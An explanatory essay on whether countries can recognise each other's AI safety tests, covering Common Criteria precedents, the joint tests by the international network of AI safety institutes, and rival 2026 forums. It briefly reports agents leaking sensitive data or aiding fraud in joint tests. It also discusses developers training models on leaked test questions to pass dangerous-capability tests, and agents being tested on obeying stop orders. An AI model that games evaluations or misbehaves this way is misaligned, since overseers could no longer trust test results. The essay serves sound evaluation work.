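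Countries need a common definition of an AI incident to learn from each other's failures. An AI agent might wipe a hospital's appointment list without injuring anyone. If the country's reporting rules cover only physical harm, the hospital need not report it, and hospitals abroad that use the same agent get no warning. At the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, an adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry said that regulators had no guaranteed way to hear of failures in other countries (*Thematic discussion 3*). States within a country need a common definition too, and Tanner and colleagues report that New York and California have coordinated theirs.

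Incident records can also show whether a test works. Celeste Saulo, head of the World Meteorological Organization, told the UN session that weather services build trust in a forecast by comparing it with the weather that follows. AI testers could likewise compare test results with recorded incidents. If attackers keep hijacking a model that passed a hijacking test, the test is too easy. But if two countries record different events, each may conclude that its own test works and the other's doesn't.

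Countries can share a danger threshold only if their test scores are comparable. A rule against releasing any model that scores above 30% on a hacking test means little if one country's test is twice as hard as another's. Rules can also use the same word to mean different things. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian IT company, said that it had tried to use AI to match up different countries' rules and found this much harder than expected. "Transparency" in ISO's standards meant that a model had to be explainable, but in the EU's AI Act it meant keeping evidence such as system logs, so a company could meet one requirement and fail the other.

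A country without its own testers has to act on someone else's results or do nothing. Pakistan's delegate told the session that "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess". If American and Chinese testers disagreed about a model, such a country would have little basis other than its politics for deciding which result to accept.

### What happened to Common Criteria certificates

Governments have already tried to accept each other's tests of firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. They use the Common Criteria, a set of rules for testing the security of IT products, which replaced separate American, Canadian and European rules. A French smart-card maker, for example, pays a licensed laboratory to test its card. A French government agency checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other member countries accept without repeating the test.

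Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States signed the first recognition agreement in 1998, and more than 30 countries now belong. About half issue certificates, and the rest only accept them. Before a country may issue certificates, experts from other members watch its agency supervise real tests, and they come back periodically to check.

The rules define seven levels of assurance. At level 2 a laboratory tests the product using some design documents, and at level 4 it also examines source code. A higher level means the laboratory looked more closely, not that the product is more secure. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002, and Microsoft kept fixing serious flaws in it for years.

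Until 2014 members accepted each other's certificates up to level 4. But manufacturers could write their own lists of security claims, so two firewalls could both hold level 4 certificates after passing different tests. Laboratories also interpreted the rules differently, and an evaluation could take so long that the product was out of date by the time it was certified. The United States had already begun to insist on a fixed list of requirements for each type of product.

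In 2014 the members reduced the range of certificates they would accept. They now recognise certificates based on a "collaborative protection profile", which experts from several countries write together to set out the requirements and test steps for one type of product. Without such a profile, they accept certificates only up to level 2. A smaller group of European states kept accepting higher levels from each other, especially for smart cards, where their laboratories had developed detailed common methods. States therefore accepted more of each other's certificates where they had agreed exactly what a tester should do.

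China and Russia never joined the arrangement under which countries recognize each other's Common Criteria certificates. China adopted the text of the Common Criteria as a national standard but certifies products itself, and Russia also runs its own scheme. So countries can use the same written test and still refuse to accept each other's results. The Common Criteria also don't cover the strength of the encryption algorithms inside a product, which each country judges for itself. Members could agree on the rest partly because they had excluded the component they distrusted most.

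### Inspect and the ISO/IEC standards

AI testers already share software. UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a "solver" that gives them to the model, and a "scorer" that grades the answers. A Brazilian tester could keep the solver and replace the English tasks with Portuguese ones. Inspect also saves a record of each run, so a second tester can see how the first one reached a score.

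Inspect's users include independent testing groups such as METR and Apollo Research. The software can test DeepSeek's models as well as OpenAI's. No Chinese public body is known to use it, but people can download it without telling UK AISI. Singapore gives away similar software called Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

ISO and IEC's joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, includes both the United States and China. The American standards body ANSI runs its secretariat, and it held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. One of its documents, ISO/IEC TS 4213, sets out how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into classes, as guard models do. Common measures matter because a single figure can mislead. If 100 of 10,000 messages are dangerous and a guard model flags 120 messages, 90 of them dangerous, then:

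- it catches 90% of the dangerous messages (its recall);
- 75% of its alarms are correct (its precision);
- it sorts 99.6% of all messages correctly (its accuracy).

If 1% of test cases are harmful, a guard model that never flags anything is 99% accurate. A country that reported only accuracy would make this useless model look almost as good as one that works.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in 2025, gives an overview of how to test AI systems. These documents describe methods and measures, but they don't contain a hacking test or set a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

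The United States and China both have organisations in ILAC, an international arrangement under which accreditation bodies accept each other's judgment that a laboratory is competent. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts membership of ILAC or a related arrangement as one sign that a country is ready to recognise foreign AI certificates. But an accreditor checks whether a laboratory follows a method properly, so governments would first have to agree on the method.

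### Three joint tests

Ten governments have been working on common methods since November 2024 through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), the network's original aims included mutual recognition of national risk assessments. It has since concentrated on the science of measurement and changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). China and India are not members.

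For the first joint test, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that on one benchmark, a public set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British test and 89.9% in the Singaporean test. If a score above 93% had counted as dangerous, Singapore would have let the model through and the other two countries would have stopped it.

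The testers compared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their programs picked out the final answer differently. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

On a reading test, the Americans got a score of 82.7 from the model, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. The gap was not a mistake, because the Americans had spent more time improving their instructions to the model. Their score is better evidence of what the model can do with carefully written instructions, and the British score may be closer to what a casual user would get. Anyone setting a danger threshold has to specify which of these it refers to.

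Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, published in 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). It used more than 6,000 translated prompts to measure how well two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, followed safety rules in ten languages. An AI model scored the answers and people checked them. The languages included Mandarin and Cantonese, but *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists no Chinese institute among the participants.

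Not every member that took part was an independent tester. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's role in the second test as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan experts checked the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but Singapore ran the models on its own platform. Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation, so it could not have disputed a result.

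The third test, also in 2025, was about AI agents, and Kenya and France contributed new tasks. Half of the test checked, in nine languages, whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one model behaved safely in at most about 57% of cases in any language, and the other in at most about 35%. In the earlier test of ordinary conversations, the best results were around 99%. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is only a rough indication that agents are harder to make safe.

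The two AI models that graded the agents' behaviour disagreed with human judges about 23% and 28% of the time, which is a more worrying result for comparability. In most languages the models were too lenient. A country that used AI graders could therefore report that an agent was safe when a country that used human judges on the same records would not.

In the other half, Britain, the EU and Australia tested hacking ability and changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process made almost no difference. But the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have been too low.

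The Network published its first agreed guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells testers to always use the same scoring rules and graders when comparing models, but lets them vary the instructions to find out the best each model can do. The guidance builds on a NIST draft, which the other nine members evidently did not reject for being American.

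The guidance, however, covers the easier part of the problem. It leaves out the tests that matter most for a danger threshold: tests of agents, attempts to get past safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a human user. The Network plans to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance does not oblige members to accept each other's results. The United States does not appear on the published lists of participants in the second and third tests.

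### The forums of 2026

The UN dialogue in Geneva was much larger than the Network. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Costa Rica's co-chair opened the session on safety by saying that the world "does not need more AI principles" but a common way to prove that people apply them. Costa Rica proposed that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages. It also proposed that they start work on mutual recognition of testing, auditing and certification. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested that the UN draw up templates for such recognition.

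The proposal has made little progress. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an abstract of the co-chairs' summary, lists four areas of growing agreement: AI's promise, the gaps between countries, human rights and the need for cooperation. It does not list recognition of tests. The next session is in New York in May 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that the process cannot bind the United States or China, and argues that smaller coalitions that agree on common evaluation methods are more promising. In Geneva, Japan described one such effort, in which its officials have been working with Singapore to compare the G7's reporting framework for AI developers with the guidelines of ASEAN, the group of South-East Asian states. They found many more similarities than gaps.

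China founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), ten days after the UN dialogue began. On 16 July, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, lists Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya among the signatories, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs adds Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

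WAICO's tasks include aligning its members' technical standards. The agreement creates a council and a secretariat but no testing body, though the council may add one. It takes effect after three ratifications, and two of three members would then form a quorum, so two countries could in principle take decisions for the whole organisation. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some experts thought WAICO was mostly for show.

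A separate Chinese proposal is closer to practical testing. At a UN technology summit in Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate models. The proposal's value will depend on whether foreign testers can run the benchmarks themselves and publish results that reflect badly on Chinese companies.

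The main American-led grouping, Pax Silica, covers supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. After a summit in June, it had 24 signatories, including the EU. Many of them wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models after the Fable 5 export order. A test that all the signatories accepted would not have given them that reassurance.

| Forum | Members | Joint work on testing |
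|---|---|---|
| International Network | Ten, including the United States but not China | Three joint tests and agreed guidance |
| ISO/IEC subcommittee SC 42 | Open to national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China | Published methods and measures, no danger thresholds |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Proposals |
| WAICO | 38 founding members by November 2026 | A stated aim |
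| Chinese evaluation initiative | Open to organisations worldwide | An invitation to pool benchmarks |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories in June 2026 | None announced |

### The benefits and costs of several testers

Some duplication is useful because different testers make different mistakes. If three testers each miss a flaw 30% of the time, and their misses are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all rely on one benchmark, all three will miss any flaw it doesn't test for, and the rate at which they all miss a flaw stays near 30%.

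Real testers are somewhere in between. Perhaps 10% of flaws are of a kind that nobody has thought to test for, and the testers miss the remaining flaws independently of one another. If each tester still misses 30% of all flaws, all three will miss about 11%, and adding a fourth would reduce this only to about 10%. Countries therefore gain more from a tester who has different ideas or speaks another language than from another laboratory that works the same way.

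Even so, running the same benchmark twice can help. Singapore's low score in the first joint test was noticed because two other countries had run the same problems on the same model. If Singapore had been the only tester, it would probably have published 89.9%.

Adding testers also produces more false alarms, as adding a second guard model does. Governments could respond to a single alarm by running another test instead of immediately blocking the tested model.

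Separate national schemes also need a lot of diplomacy. Ten states that want to recognise each other's results through bilateral agreements need 45 of them, one for each pair, and thirty states need 435. With one common scheme, ten states need only ten accessions, and an eleventh can join without negotiating with each of the others.

Testing in each country also takes time. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, according to NIST, only 59 days after GLM-5.2. Ten two-week national tests, run one after another, would take 20 weeks, more than twice as long. The tests could run at the same time, but the developer would need enough staff to deal with ten testers at once. Google could manage that more easily than a start-up in Nairobi. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that standard tests would help new companies even if they were compulsory in some countries and voluntary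 in others.

### Sharing tests without full trust

Publishing test code, as UK AISI does with Inspect, requires the least of countries that distrust each other. But developers can train models on published questions, so publishing works better for the software that runs a test than for the questions.

States could instead agree on a protocol and write their own secret questions, much as TPM 2.0 lets each country use its own algorithm. To make scores comparable, each state could run the same open-weight models on its own test. If a range of these models averaged 40% on an American test and 50% on an Indian one, the Indian test would be about ten points easier. A danger threshold of 30% on the American test would then correspond to roughly 40% on the Indian one. The conversion would be less reliable for closed models much stronger than any in the comparison.

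Each state would have to publish its scores for the reference models but could keep its questions secret, so neither could inspect the other's. A dishonest state might show its questions to its own companies, which could then train their models to fail a test of dangerous abilities. The other state's test would still catch those models, as long as its questions had not leaked too. This seems the best option for rivals, because neither has to rely on the other's test alone.

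Developing a test jointly requires more trust, because each side's experts see the whole test and learn what the other side knows and fears. Britain and the United States can work this way, as they did on Kimi K3, but they already share intelligence. Even within the Network, Canada's institute recommends withholding details of tests for hacking and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Rivals could more easily work together on a test of whether an agent obeys an order to stop, since the questions would be of little use to an attacker.

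Testing in a third country requires both sides to trust the host. Customers of the Swiss company Crypto AG were wrong to trust it. The developer's government must also let the host use the model, and the American order of June 2026 would have blocked a laboratory in Singapore as completely as one in Beijing. Third-country testing is therefore more dependable for open-weight models.

Singapore is the most obvious host. It has led much of the Network's joint testing. A speaker from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI also told the UN session that 100 experts from around the world had met in Singapore in May to agree on principles for managing AI agents. Kenya has ties to both camps, because it belongs to the Network and has signed the WAICO agreement. But it would need the computers and the authority to run a whole test itself, which it lacked when it checked the Swahili answers in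 2025.
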